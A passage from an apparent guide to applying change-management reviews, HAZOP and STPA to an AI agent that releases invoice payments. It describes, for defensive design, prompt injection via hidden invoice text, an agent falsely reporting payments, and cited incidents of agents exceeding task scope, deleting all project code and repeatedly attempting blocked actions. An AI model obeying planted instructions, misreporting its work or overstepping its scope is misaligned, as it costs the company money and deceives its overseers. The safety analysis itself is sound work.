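Some problems appear only in use, even after a good review and a clean check, so the agent starts with a limit of €100 per payment and €1,500 per day. Suppose 350 of last month's invoices were small enough to qualify. At that rate, the agent would release about 320 payments in 20 working days, and it could send out at most €30,000, including any mistaken payments. Whether 320 payments are enough to justify the full limit depends on how rare the errors that worry the owners are.

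The owners should write down which events will end the trial before it starts. One payment to the wrong vendor might be enough, while a late payment might only need a note in the log. If they wait until something goes wrong, they will be deciding when the clerks are busy and the savings are already in the budget.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a limited start that worked roughly this way. OpenAI had allowed limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff then observed new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and the company paused access. It used what it had learned to build new evaluations, improve the model's alignment over long tasks, monitor whole sequences of actions and give users more visibility and control. It restored access only after making these changes, and again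 in limited form.

A plant would treat the restoration as a new change, because the original approval relied on evaluations that turned out to be incomplete and no longer justified the permission. OpenAI produced new evidence, added conditions and reopened access on a small scale, which is close to what a second review would require. Its account does not establish how well the new measures work, and a company has reasons to describe its own recovery favorably.

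OpenAI concludes that releasing systems in stages is valuable. That seems right, but the case is also evidence against relying on checks before start-up. Careful, motivated people had tested the model, and the failures still appeared only in use. The limited start protected the company because few people had access and OpenAI could withdraw it. An agent that has become essential to the monthly accounts is harder to stop, so the clerks should keep releasing some payments themselves, at least so that they remember how.

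### Records and close-out

Laughland found that change procedures often had no visible link to the plant's safety documents, so a change could go ahead while the drawings still showed the old plant. The refinery's operators couldn't get drawings of the plant as it was built. OSHA's refinery inspectors issued 37 citations for piping and instrument diagrams that were missing or wrong.

One change can affect many documents. In Clarke's example, a plant that adds an emergency valve upstream of a pump must revise its standard and emergency operating procedures, maintenance procedures, shutdown tests, safety case and plan for fighting a fire in that area. He suspects he has left some out. The payment request affects fewer documents. The clerks' instructions and the plan for recovering a wrong payment must be ready before the agent starts, because people will need them on the first day. The company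 can update other records, such as the description of controls it gives its auditors, after the agent starts but before close-out.

Out-of-date records also cause errors in later reviews. Waugh, LaPlante and Pastirik (2014) describe management of change as an umbrella over the plant's current safety design, because it tests each proposal against that design. If the list of permissions still shows a clerk releasing every payment, a team later reviewing a new email tool will assume a safeguard that no longer exists.

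At close-out, somebody confirms that every action is complete. The refinery had no formal way of doing this, and at many sites paper requests got lost between offices. Laughland mentions one company that cut its uncompleted changes from 120 to zero by 2007, after it started tracking them. The figure measures completed paperwork, not safety, but unfinished actions are often the safeguards that the reviewers asked for.

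An office with several agents could track a few figures. Clarke suggests counting emergency changes, temporary changes past their end date, and open requests at each stage. Gambetti and colleagues' longer list includes the share of work orders that staff wrongly treated as replacements in kind, and the gap between the shares of senior managers and routine users who believe the system is effective. AWS recommends a periodic review, perhaps quarterly, of whether each agent still fits the business process it serves. This would catch a change in the company that nobody reported as a change to the agent, such as a new rule that two people must approve payments to foreign vendors.

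### Temporary and emergency changes

A temporary widening goes through the same stages, but its end date matters more. Suppose the office wants to raise the limit to €800 for one week in December to clear a backlog. The Joint Research Centre recommends recording a temporary change in all the documents it affects and allowing only a fixed number of extensions, after which the plant must either reverse the change or treat it as permanent. Clarke accepts one or two extensions if somebody reviews each one properly, but after three months he no longer considers the change temporary.

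The audits suggest many plants fall short of this. The refinery had no time limit for temporary changes, the gas terminal had no defined way to track them, and auditors at a chemical plant in the Middle East wanted routine reviews to stop them from running past their end dates. An automatic end date would solve much of this, but someone could still renew the €800 limit every week for months.

Emergency changes are harder to review because people have a good reason to hurry. Piong, Chin and colleagues (2017), in *The Contribution of Management of Change to Process Safety Accident*, sorted 149 failures of change management by the kind of change. Changes made after a breakdown accounted for 46, and temporary changes for 15. In the breakdown cases, they found staff who simplified the risk assessment or fitted substandard parts under pressure to resume production.

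Staff may still make emergency changes when the rules don't provide for them. Clarke describes a plant where the manager must sign every request on paper. Staff working weekends and night shifts may avoid the procedure because they fear a reprimand when the manager returns. Clarke recommends that a company decide beforehand who may approve a change outside working hours, how they should assess the risk, and what they may not approve at all. The normal process then has to take over within a fixed period, usually 24 hours.

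Suppose the clerk who releases larger payments falls ill on a Friday evening, and 40 invoices of up to €2,000 are due on Saturday. An emergency rule might let the duty manager raise the agent's limit for those 40 invoices only. The permission would end after 24 hours unless the head of finance confirmed it. The rule should also require the duty manager to consider whether this is an emergency. It may not be one, because the company might only owe a few late fees, and another employee could probably release the payments by hand.

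No one should need approval to narrow the agent's authority in a hurry. If a clerk sees a suspicious payment, she should be able to stop all of the agent's payments and explain afterwards. Turning the permission back on widens the agent's authority, so it requires a change review.

### What the accident figures can show

A change review takes time, and the owners may reasonably ask what plants have gained from it. Piong and colleagues repeat a claim that 80% of large accidents trace back to a failure in management of change. They cite Gambetti and colleagues, who write only that "a study determined" the figure and don't name the study. The only paper in their reference list with management of change in its title is a 2012 conference paper by Yasser Almowalad, but they don't connect the figure to it. The figure is best left out of the argument until somebody finds the original study.

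Piong and colleagues' own count is much lower. They screened more than 1,000 accidents from American, European, Japanese and German databases, covering 1990 to 2015, and kept the 630 that involved some element of process safety management. Most accidents had several causes, so they identified 1,633 causal factors. Management of change accounted for 149 of these (9.1%) and ranked sixth. Hazard analysis ranked first with 17.7%, closely followed by operating procedures.

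Piong and colleagues also mistakenly describe the 9.1% as a share of accidents. If each of the 149 factors belonged to a different accident, management of change played a part in 24% of the 630 accidents. The share is lower if some accidents had more than one such factor, and it falls below 15% if the accidents they screened out are also counted.

Jarvis and Goddard, who work in insurance, examined 100 fires and explosions between 1996 and 2015 that each cost more than $50 million. They used their engineering judgement to assign up to three management failures to each loss. Management of change appeared in 14 of the 100 and ranked last among their categories. They counted six cases of deliberately bypassed safety devices separately, but accept that these could also be failures of change management, so a broader definition would give up to 20.

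The number is far smaller in the European database of major accidents. Laughland reports that ABB Consulting searched 891 reports, from 1979 to August 2017, and found four (0.4%) explicitly identified as related to management of change. The searchers tried many terms and read over 100 entries. Laughland finds the result hard to believe and blames the poor quality of the reports. Piong and colleagues used the same database as one of their sources, but they classified the causes themselves. The difference between 0.4% and 9.1% probably comes more from how people fill in and read accident reports than from how plants manage change.

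Inspectors in OSHA's refinery programme typically spent about 1,000 hours on each inspection. They issued 92 citations for management of change, about 9% of the total, and 39 of the 92 were for failing to establish or implement a procedure at all. Laughland says nobody had used the procedure in any of the four European accidents, although his own summary states this for only three. These cases suggest that getting people to use the procedure may matter more than refining it. The evidence is not strong, because an inspector can spot a missing procedure much more easily than a careless review.

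None of these figures measures how many accidents management of change prevents. Two industries could each have 100 accidents a year from causes unrelated to change. In the first, changes would cause another 100 accidents without review, but review prevents 90 of them. In the second, changes would cause only 10, and review prevents none. Changes then account for 10 of 110 accidents, or 9.1%, in both industries, so their accident databases would look the same even though review is effective only in the first.

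Estimating the benefit of review would require counting changes as well as accidents, and comparing reviewed and unreviewed changes that were about equally dangerous. Plants can rarely make that comparison because they send their riskier changes to review, and unreviewed changes often leave no record. Sending riskier changes to review could also make a good procedure look harmful, since those changes might lead to more accidents even after review.

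A company with agents is better placed to collect such data. Its systems can log every change of permission, including those that skipped review, and every payment that followed. It can also record how often reviewers altered or refused a request. If 50 requests go through without reviewers changing a single condition, the company should find out whether the requests were excellent or the reviewers aren't examining them closely enough.

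## HAZOP applied to an agent's tool calls

The payment request scored high enough for a full review, so a team must look for ways it could go wrong. Process plants usually do this with HAZOP, which Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, calls the most commonly used method of its kind. According to ASEMS's *HAZOP*, part of the UK Ministry of Defence's safety guidance, ICI developed it in the early 1960s after examining the review techniques used across the company and concluding that the quality of reviews depended too heavily on who was on the team.

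### How a plant runs the study

The team divides the plant's diagrams into nodes, such as a line or a vessel. For each node, it writes down the design intent, which is how the node should behave. It then combines a parameter, such as flow or pressure, with a fixed list of guide words to produce possible deviations from that intent. The international standard, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), usually known as IEC 61882, follows the same idea but uses its own vocabulary. For example, Primatech's *Comparison of HAZOP Application Guide* notes that the standard calls a node a "part".

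Risky Thinking's *Guide Words* gives the meanings of the seven basic words. Applied to the flow in a pipe, they work like this:

| Guide word | Meaning | Flow in a pipe |
|---|---|---|
| No | The intended thing does not happen at all | Nothing flows |
| More | A larger quantity | Too much flows |
| Less | A smaller quantity | Too little flows |
| As well as | Something extra | Water comes through with the cyclohexane |
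| Part of | Something missing | One ingredient of a mixture is absent |
| Reverse | The logical opposite | The liquid flows backwards |
| Other than | Complete substitution | A different liquid flows |

Teams can add four timing words: "early" and "late" for clock time, and "before" and "after" for the order of steps. These are useful for procedures, where someone can do the right thing at the wrong time. The 2016 edition of the standard added an example HAZOP of a procedure, which is closer to an agent's work than a pipe is.

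For each deviation that makes sense, the team identifies causes and consequences and asks whether the existing safeguards are adequate. If they are not, it records an action. The team then repeats this for the remaining guide words, parameters and nodes. At Flixborough, combining the guide word "more" with the parameter "pressure" could have led a team to the weakness in the bypass. One cause would be an operator letting the pressure run high during start-up, and the consequence would be a burst pipe. The safeguard was a set of safety valves, but they opened only above the pressure at which staff had tested the pipe, so the action would have been to test it at a higher pressure.

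ASEMS describes the team as multidisciplinary, with substantial experience of the system. Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment* makes the leader responsible for choosing the members, chairing the meetings and ensuring that the analysis is complete. It also says that the leader should be independent. For the payment request, the leader therefore could not be the manager whose clerks would save 45 hours a month.

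Rushton, Gowers and colleagues surveyed ten companies for *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations* and found that a large majority had modified the chemical industry's HAZOP guidelines in their own ways. A few limited the hours per session to guard against fatigue, while others left session length to the leader.

Figures for the total effort are harder to find. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, recorded the hours two contractors spent while competing to supply the same military equipment. Each used HAZOP along with checklists and experience from similar projects. They spent 344 and 350 hours on a first list of hazards, safety criteria and an initial safety case, plus 165 and 200 hours setting up a hazard log. Much of that time presumably went into writing, so the figures don't show how long the HAZOP meetings lasted.

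### The payment tool as a node

Plants normally carry out a HAZOP at the final design stage, before construction starts. NSW Department of Planning's *Hazardous Industry Planning Advisory Paper No 8 HAZOP Guidelines* (2023) points out that this saves the cost of adding controls later. For the agent, the equivalent stage is after engineers have designed the tool that releases payments but before they connect it.

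Each tool becomes a node, and "release payment" would be the agent's fourth node. The parameters for that node are the payee, the amount, the timing and the number of calls.

The team must then write the design intent, and its wording affects which problems the review can find. Suppose the team writes, "The tool pays the vendor named on the invoice the amount shown." If a fraudster sends a convincing fake invoice in the name of a vendor on file, the agent can pay it without departing from that intent. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) explains that HAZOP assumes a problem can arise only from a deviation, so the team could work through every guide word and miss the fraud. A better version would be, "The tool pays a vendor what the company owes it, once, when the payment is due." Paying the fake invoice is now a deviation, which appears when the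 team applies the guide word "more" to the amount, because the company owes nothing.

The eight rows below are from a worksheet for "release payment". The safeguards are all outside the model, so they work even if it ignores its instructions. They depend on the company raising a purchase order for every purchase.

| Deviation | Cause in the agent | Consequence | Safeguard outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
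| No + number of calls | The model reports a payment but never calls the tool. | The vendor goes unpaid while the records look complete. | A program compares invoices marked as paid with the bank's list every evening. |
| More + number of calls | A confirmation arrives late, and the model tries again. | The vendor receives the money twice. | The tool refuses a second payment for the same invoice. |
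| More + amount | The model reads €45.00 as €450. | The company overpays by €405, still within the €500 limit. | The tool compares the amount with the purchase order. |
| Less + amount | The model receives only the first page of an invoice and pays the subtotal. | The vendor is short of money and complains. | The tool makes the same comparison. |
| As well as + payee | Asked to pay one vendor, the model also pays others whose invoices it has read. | Money leaves for invoices that are not yet ready for payment. | The tool accepts only the invoice assigned to the agent at that moment. |
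| Reverse + amount | The model treats a credit note as an invoice. | The company pays a vendor that owes it money. | The tool refuses documents that the ledger lists as credit notes. |
| Other than + payee | Text hidden in an invoice tells the model to pay a different vendor on file. | The wrong vendor receives the money. | The tool takes the vendor from the purchase order, not from the model. |
| Before + timing | In a long session, the model loses the instruction to hold a disputed invoice. | The company pays before it has settled the dispute. | A hold in the ledger blocks the payment. |

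The worksheet shows gaps in the request's existing conditions. A payment to a different vendor on file passes the check for known vendors, and also the 30-day check if that vendor's bank details haven't changed. The daily cap limits the total but doesn't stop the agent from paying the same €200 invoice twice. The team would therefore recommend adding the comparison with the purchase order and the block on duplicates as conditions. Someone needs to build and test each one before the permission goes live.

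Several causes in the table resemble failures described in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examines incidents involving agents that work on users' files. The model was a cause in 168 of 290 reports. In 130 of them it took an action that didn't match the user's intent, and in 50 it went beyond the scope of the task. One agent, asked to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project code. Hidden or planted instructions were a factor in 21 reports. Some agents lost their instructions when software shortened the record of a long session to make room. A team can use the counts to think of causes, but not to estimate how often agents fail, because incident reports leave out the jobs that went well.

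The team could also write its own checklist of prompts, as most of the offshore companies did. Some entries could come from published lists of faults. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes twelve faults for testing agents, including late responses, outdated values and hidden instructions. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) separates faults that an agent can read, such as a tool reported as unavailable, from those it has to infer. *When Agents Fail* (2026) adds ordinary software bugs, such as endless loops and missing parameter values.

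One reason to put every safeguard outside the model is that an agent may notice a wrong tool call only after it has run. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent's first tool call was intercepted and one value was replaced with a wrong value in the right format, such as Manchester for London. A format check would have accepted the new value, and the agent could notice the mistake only from the result. With a payment, the result may be a message that the money has gone, which comes too late to prevent the error.

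A person's approval is also a safeguard outside the model. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) recommends confirming the specific target and action before an agent uses a tool that changes something, and *AgentDoG* (2026) counts spending money without enough confirmation as a failure in itself. A clerk currently gives this approval. In each row of the worksheet, the owners must state what will replace her, and if they can't fill in the last column, they have a good reason to keep her.

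*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) tested models on simulated financial transactions and found that external guardrails can prevent visible harm while the model keeps attempting violations. The payment tool should therefore log every refusal, and a clerk should investigate if the agent tries to pay the wrong vendor ten times in a week, even if the tool blocked every attempt.

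### Counting the prompts

Four parameters and seven guide words give 28 prompts for one tool, so four tools need 112, assuming four parameters each. At five minutes per prompt, a team would finish in a little over nine hours. For a team of four, that is about 37 hours of staff time, less than the owners expect to save in one month. Applying the four timing words to every parameter as well would raise the count to 44 prompts per tool, or 176 in all.

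Some prompts mean little, such as "part of" applied to "payee" when the payee is a single vendor number. Others overlap. For example, "less" applied to time can mean "too soon", which "early" already covers. Rushton and colleagues see this redundancy as a strength because it gives the team a second chance to notice a problem, but they warn that it can make meetings tedious and people less willing to suggest causes. The company can't simply hand the list to a language model either, because only 19% to 37% of the scenarios in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) were semantically valid.

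A fifth tool adds only 28 prompts, but reviewing those alone can miss safeguards that the new tool disables. Suppose the tool lets the agent correct mistakes in purchase orders. Three of the eight rows for "release payment" rely on the purchase order to catch a bad payment, and an agent that can edit the order can make a wrong payment match it. The new tool's own worksheet would probably show little risk, because a wrong correction moves no money and a clerk can reverse it. None of the 28 new prompts directly covers the effect on payment checks, and the worksheets for the 112 old prompts still list a safeguard that no longer works.

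Process engineers know that focusing on a single node is a weakness, and *Requirements For Improved PHA Methods* lists it among the common faults of current hazard reviews. *Cascaded Safety Analysis and Test Scenario Generation Techniques for Autonomous Driving*, a study of a self-driving bus, similarly finds that ordinary HAZOP doesn't show clearly how a risk in one module affects the modules downstream.

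The team could instead examine each deviation in one tool together with each deviation in another, which would take 28 × 28 = 784 prompts for a pair of tools. Four tools make six pairs, or 4,704 prompts, and a fifth tool raises the total to 7,840. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016), which adapts HAZOP to robots, warns of this kind of combinatorial explosion.

A partial remedy that takes less work is to search the safeguards column whenever the agent gains a tool. If the new tool can alter a record that an old safeguard depends on, the team reopens those rows. This works only if someone kept the full worksheet. Some of the offshore companies recorded only the items that led to an action, and Rushton and colleagues recommend fuller records partly because they help the team rework the study when a later modification requires it. The search would catch the purchase-order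 tool, but it would miss harm that two tools cause together when neither weakens a written safeguard.

### How much a HAZOP finds

ICI wanted reviews that depended less on the people in the room. In his 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, the Finnish researcher Jouko Suokas tested how far HAZOP had achieved this. He had analysts study the same object independently and compared their results. He also compared HAZOP's findings with those of other methods and with real accidents.

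Caseley and colleagues report his figures. HAZOP's reliability for hazards reached 100% in only one of three experiments, where 100% means that an analyst or team found every hazard that anyone in the experiment found. Reliability fell as low as 50% when he also counted the events and standing conditions that could lead to an accident. Coverage was 89% when measured against the hazards that the method should be able to find, and 71% against accident reports.

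A later study gives a less favourable result, though it doesn't isolate HAZOP. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a data bank. They judged which contributing factors HAZOP and three other methods would have identified beforehand. The share was 55% overall, 66% for physical factors, 49% for human factors, and 33% for management and information. An agent that pays invoices has few physical parts, so the two lower figures are probably the better guide, though they rest on judgements about analyses that nobody carried out.

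The two military contractors offer a more direct comparison of teams. Halfway through the project, one had listed 45 hazards and the other 33, not counting some proposed extras that the customer later dropped. Of the 56 different hazards, 22 (39%) were on both lists. By the end, the contractors had listed 40 and 41, with 35 of 46 (76%) in common. A different auditor matched the lists each time, and the second did not see the first's result. Some of the remaining gap came from real differences between the two designs.

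Caseley and colleagues also estimated how many hazards both teams had missed, with a method biologists use to count animals. Assuming the teams searched independently, they multiplied the numbers each team found and divided by the number both found. The final counts give 40 × 41 ÷ 35, or about 47 hazards, one more than the teams had found between them. By that estimate, each team had found 85% to 88% of the hazards.

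This is encouraging, but the estimate assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find. If both teams missed ten hazards because neither had the right specialist, the formula would not reveal them. The teams gave 23 of the 35 shared hazards the same severity, but their ratings for two differed by three grades, with one team choosing negligible and the other catastrophic. Most of the larger gaps came from differences in design, such as one contractor's use of more toxic materials.

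Schmidt and Herbig (2019), in *PHAs at Identical Plants*, compared HAZOPs of two processes, each running at several sites. Hazards recognised at only one site were as common as hazards recognised at every site. They conclude that HAZOPs are not objective and that their value lies in disciplining a team and documenting its judgements. Some of the variation may be legitimate, since plants that look identical usually differ in some way.

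Paul Baybutt's 2015 critique of HAZOP offers reasons for results like these, but no new measurement. According to Primatech's summary, *Addressing Weaknesses in HAZOP Studies*, the method could in theory identify hazards thoroughly but is unlikely to do so in practice, because teams struggle to identify all of the design intent, guide words have limits, and there is little guidance on finding causes. Baybutt also warns that the structure of a study can give a false sense of security. A worksheet with an entry for all 112 prompts looks complete, even if the team ran out of ideas halfway through. *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, by Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, also names the quality of human imagination as a continuing difficulty.

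The company can reduce this problem because its study is small. Two teams could each spend two hours and 20 minutes on the 28 prompts for "release payment" and then compare lists. If one team finds 12 hazards and the other finds 10, with only four in common, the formula gives an estimate of 30 hazards in total, of which the teams have found 18. The owners should then keep looking before they approve the permission.

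### HAZOP and language models so far

No HAZOP of a language-model agent appears to have been published, so the method's effectiveness on one remains untested. The closest work concerns other kinds of AI. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis* adapts nodes and guide words to systems that contain machine learning, using an underwater vehicle as its example. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists HAZOP among strategies for managing the risks of language models. In a presentation from the British regulator HSE, Chambers (2025) proposed combining HAZOP with three other methods for AI in industry, though he was not setting out HSE policy.

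Researchers analysing the hazards of agents have tended to choose STPA, which starts from losses and looks for control actions that could lead to them. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to a calendar agent, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses it with two related methods on a coding agent. The main reason, given in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), is that splitting a complex system into components misses what emerges when they interact. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues more broadly that HAZOP's assumptions about what causes accidents are no longer complete. She developed STPA, so she is not neutral, but the purchase-order tool is the kind of case she has in mind. Nobody seems to have run both HAZOP and STPA on the same agent and counted what each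 found.

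## STPA applied to an agent and the people who supervise it

Unlike HAZOP, which starts from one part of a design, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the losses the owners cannot accept and works back to the decisions that could cause them. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out the method in four steps. STPA assumes that an accident can happen without any part failing. In one of the handbook's examples, a car rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The device worked as designed when it disabled cars parked on a moving ferry. Nobody could drive them off, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

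### Losses, hazards and the control structure

In the first step, the team lists the losses that the people involved would find unacceptable. Two will do for the accounts-payable agent: the company loses money it cannot recover, or a supplier stops delivering because it hasn't been paid. The team then looks for hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that would lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions were bad enough. The owners can't control how quickly a fraudster empties his account, but they have some control over whether money reaches it. That suggests two hazards:

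- **H1.** The company has sent money that it does not owe.
- **H2.** The company has not paid a debt that is due.

Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than seven to ten hazards and leaving out their causes, so "the model misreads an invoice" doesn't belong on the list yet. The team then inverts each hazard to get a constraint, such as "the company must not send money that it does not owe." They can add a second constraint in case the first fails: somebody must notice a wrong payment while the bank can still recall it. The request already includes a clerk who reads the payment log every evening, but that may be too late if the bank settles payments within seconds.

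In the second step, the team draws the control structure, which shows who or what controls what. A controller gives orders, called control actions, and receives feedback. It acts on its picture of the situation, which may be wrong. An arrow on the drawing means only that one controller can give another an order, and the order may still go unheeded. With the new permission in place, there are four controllers above the bank:

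- The head of finance sets the agent's limits and decides whether to renew its permission. She hears about errors from the clerks.
- The clerk decides on drafts outside the limits and can stop the agent. She sees those drafts with their invoices, the evening log, and any complaints from vendors.
- The agent drafts payments and releases those within its limits. It receives invoices, vendor records, and the payment tool's acceptance or refusal of each payment.
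- The payment tool sends instructions to the bank. It receives the bank's confirmations, and it checks each payment against the ledger and the purchase orders.

A drawing this small is enough to begin with. Holthaus writes in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that a typical control structure there has 10 to 15 boxes. Engineers looking at one with only four immediately noticed that a controller lacked the feedback it needed for its decisions.

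The payment structure has a similar gap. Once the agent reaches its daily cap, the remaining drafts go to the clerk, but nothing alerts her that they are waiting. She used to check the queue throughout the day because every draft came to her. With 900 fewer drafts a month, she may check it less often, and the cap, which guards against H1, could then cause H2.

### Four ways to release a payment unsafely

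The third step takes each control action and asks when it would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types of unsafe control action, and they describe the list as provably complete:

1. The controller does not give the action when it is needed.
2. The controller gives the action in a situation where it causes a hazard.
3. The controller gives the action too early, too late or in the wrong order.
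4. The action stops too soon or continues too long.

The fourth type applies only to actions that last for some time. Releasing one payment has no duration, so for that type the team can treat the agent's daily run of payments as the action.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent does not release a payment when an undisputed invoice falls due. | H2 | The agent must release every undisputed payment within its limits by the due date. |
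| Given | The agent releases a payment for goods that the company never ordered. | H1 | The agent must not release a payment without a genuine order. |
| Wrong time | The agent releases a payment before the goods arrive. | H1 | The agent must wait until somebody has confirmed the delivery. |
| Wrong duration | The agent continues its run after a clerk has reported a suspected fraud. | H1 | The run must stop as soon as a clerk reports a suspected fraud. |

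Each entry describes the real situation, regardless of what the agent believes about it. An entry such as "The agent pays because it wrongly believes the goods have arrived" would mix the unsafe action with one of its causes, and the team might then overlook other causes. STPA is a worst-case method, so the team lists an unsafe action even where a safeguard exists. The second row therefore stays in the table even though the payment tool compares each payment with a purchase order.

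The four controllers have seven control actions in total, which makes 28 questions. HAZOP also produced 28 prompts for one tool, but more than half of the STPA questions concern people. For instance, the head of finance might renew the permission when she shouldn't, or the clerk might stop the agent too late. The HAZOP worksheet for "release payment" had no row for either.

The completeness claim covers the types, and a team can still overlook a situation within one of them.

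### Two loss scenarios

In the fourth step, the team identifies loss scenarios, which describe how a hazard could come about. In one kind, a controller takes an unsafe action, and the team looks for the reason. In the other, a controller gives the right order but it doesn't take effect.

The third row of the table is an example of the first kind. Suppose the agent checks the ledger for deliveries, and warehouse staff tick a box there when goods arrive. They often forget, so somebody set the ledger to tick the box automatically after seven days. When an order is nine days late, the ledger shows it as delivered, the agent pays, and the evening log lists an ordinary payment to a known vendor. If the vendor then goes bankrupt, the money is lost.

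The clerk knew about the automatic tick and used to phone the warehouse when a delivery looked doubtful. Nobody had written that down, so nothing in the request to remove her approval showed that the calls would stop too. The team can now add a constraint that the ledger must show a delivery only when a person has confirmed it, and that the payment tool must block payment without that confirmation.

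For the second kind, suppose the clerk notices two odd payments on a Friday afternoon and stops the agent. Her screen shows that the permission is off. However, the payment tool has already placed 30 payments in a file that goes to the bank at six o'clock, and stopping the agent doesn't affect the file. The engineer's pre-start check had confirmed only that a clerk could switch off the permission. The constraint is that a stop must also hold every payment that has not yet reached the bank, and the clerk must see which ones have already gone.

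A list of single causes, such as "the ledger is wrong", would leave out the combination of events in each scenario. Leveson and Thomas call such lists the most common mistake at this step. Beginners also find the step hard. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal procedure for people who get stuck, and hopes it will help reviewers find gaps. STPA teams may well differ in what they find, as HAZOP teams do.

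### What disappears with the approval

On the drawing, removing the clerk's approval takes a controller out of the path of about 900 payments a month.

Without her, the owners lose a feedback path, because the drafts she sent back showed them which invoices the agent handled badly. They then learn of a mistake only if the payment tool rejects it, the clerk spots it in the log, or a vendor complains. Vendors will probably complain about being underpaid but may keep quiet about being overpaid, so the remaining feedback is weakest for the mistakes that cost the company money.

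This undermines the renewal after 90 days. The head of finance is supposed to review the agent's errors before she signs, but fewer will be listed partly because nobody is looking for them. A clerk could compare a random sample of released payments with their invoices. If each check takes three minutes, as it does for drafts now, checking one payment in twenty would take about two and a quarter hours a month.

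An outage at Google in 2021 shows how a precaution can fail when nobody receives the feedback. *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, a USENIX article (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024), describes a program that reduced a service's quota of computing resources when the service seemed to use less than it had. The program received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, so it calculated a new quota well below what the service needed. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but it never notified anyone that the reduction was pending. The quota then fell and caused a significant outage.

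Holthaus, who seems to be describing the same outage, puts the delay at 30 days. He adds that some indicators had signalled the coming change, but no engineer was monitoring them. Google's engineers had given much attention to how the program adjusted quotas but had understood the information it received less well. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report the same imbalance in other systems they have analysed. The evening payment log could fail in a similar way if the clerk who reads it goes on holiday and nobody takes over.

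### From constraints to enforceable rules

A constraint protects the company only if something enforces it. Doshi and five colleagues work through enforcement for a calendar agent in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*. Their agent has three tools, which list events, change an event and send email. When a new entry clashes with an existing one, the agent rearranges the calendar and informs the people affected.

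In their example, a user adds an appointment at noon the next day for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease. The appointment clashes with a work meeting with Bob, so the agent offers to move the meeting to three o'clock, and the user agrees. Although no attacker is involved, the agent's email to colleagues discloses the appointment.

The analysis begins with the people concerned, here the user and the others attending the meeting. For each group, Doshi and colleagues ask what its members value and turn that into a loss. The user values privacy, so a leak is a loss. The attendees value timely notice, so a delay is a loss. The next questions are which behaviours could cause these losses and which losses matter enough to address. This is a shorter route than the handbook's, since it includes neither a control structure nor the four types of unsafe action. It leads to two requirements:

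- Emails about a change must contain only essential details of the event, with no private information unless the user authorises it.
- After changing an event, the agent must promptly notify all the other attendees.

A language model can try to follow these requirements, but a program can't verify them, because words like "essential" and "promptly" call for judgement. Doshi and colleagues therefore rewrite both as exact rules. The first rule makes all details of an event private from anyone not attending it. Anything derived from those details is at least as private, and an email must exclude whatever is private from its recipient. The second rule requires one email to every attendee directly after each change.

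The first rule would have prevented the leak. Bob is not on the attendance list for the medical appointment, so none of its details may reach him, and no program has to recognise that the title is sensitive.

The rules then fall into four tiers. The payment examples in the last column are additions.

| Tier | What happens | Calendar agent | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | The system refuses the action. | Private details go into an email. | A vendor's bank details go into an email. |
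| Mustlist | The system requires the action. | Each attendee gets an email after a change. | Each released payment gets an entry in the log. |
| Allowlist | The action proceeds without a question. | The agent sends the first notice to each attendee. | The agent pays for a confirmed delivery within its limits. |
| Confirmation | A person must decide. | The user wants to include private information. | The payment exceeds €500. |

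Something outside the agent has to intercept each tool call and apply the rules before the call runs. It needs information on which data are private and which tools can send data out. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, has only minimal, optional annotations for this. Doshi and colleagues would require at least three labels, covering what a tool can do (such as read, write or execute), whether its data are confidential, and whether its output is verified. A label could also be "unsure", in which case the system would prompt a person for input.

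Such labels would help prevent the leak of bank details through two tools that are harmless on their own. If one tool marks the details as private and the other is marked as writing outside the company, a single rule can block the flow, whichever tool came first. The rule fails if a label is wrong. A company can probably trust the labels on tools it built itself, but for other tools Doshi and colleagues suggest using trusted vendors or requiring certification.

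They tested the idea in Alloy, a language for describing a system in formal logic. Their model contains the tools, messages, steps and labels, and it defines a leak as private data reaching an unauthorised tool. Alloy's analyser tries every sequence of steps up to a set length. It quickly found violations without the rules, such as private data in an external email, and found none with them. Under the rules, the agent could still create an event, move it and email the participants.

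The result does not guarantee how a working agent will behave. The search covered only sequences up to a fixed length, so it would miss a leak that needed a longer one. It also examined a description of the system, not a running system, and every label in that description was correct. When the paper appeared in January 2026, the engine for intercepting real tool calls had not been built. Trials on real tools, to measure how many risky interactions the rules cover and how often they interrupt people, were still planned.

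The rules may also conflict. The most conservative policy in the paper blocks all email after the agent has listed the user's events. The agent presumably has to list events to find a clash, so this policy would also block the notices that the second rule requires. Doshi and colleagues accept some loss of usefulness in return for stronger assurance, and they prefer agents with one narrow task. The size of that loss for a company has yet to be measured.

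### What an analysis costs

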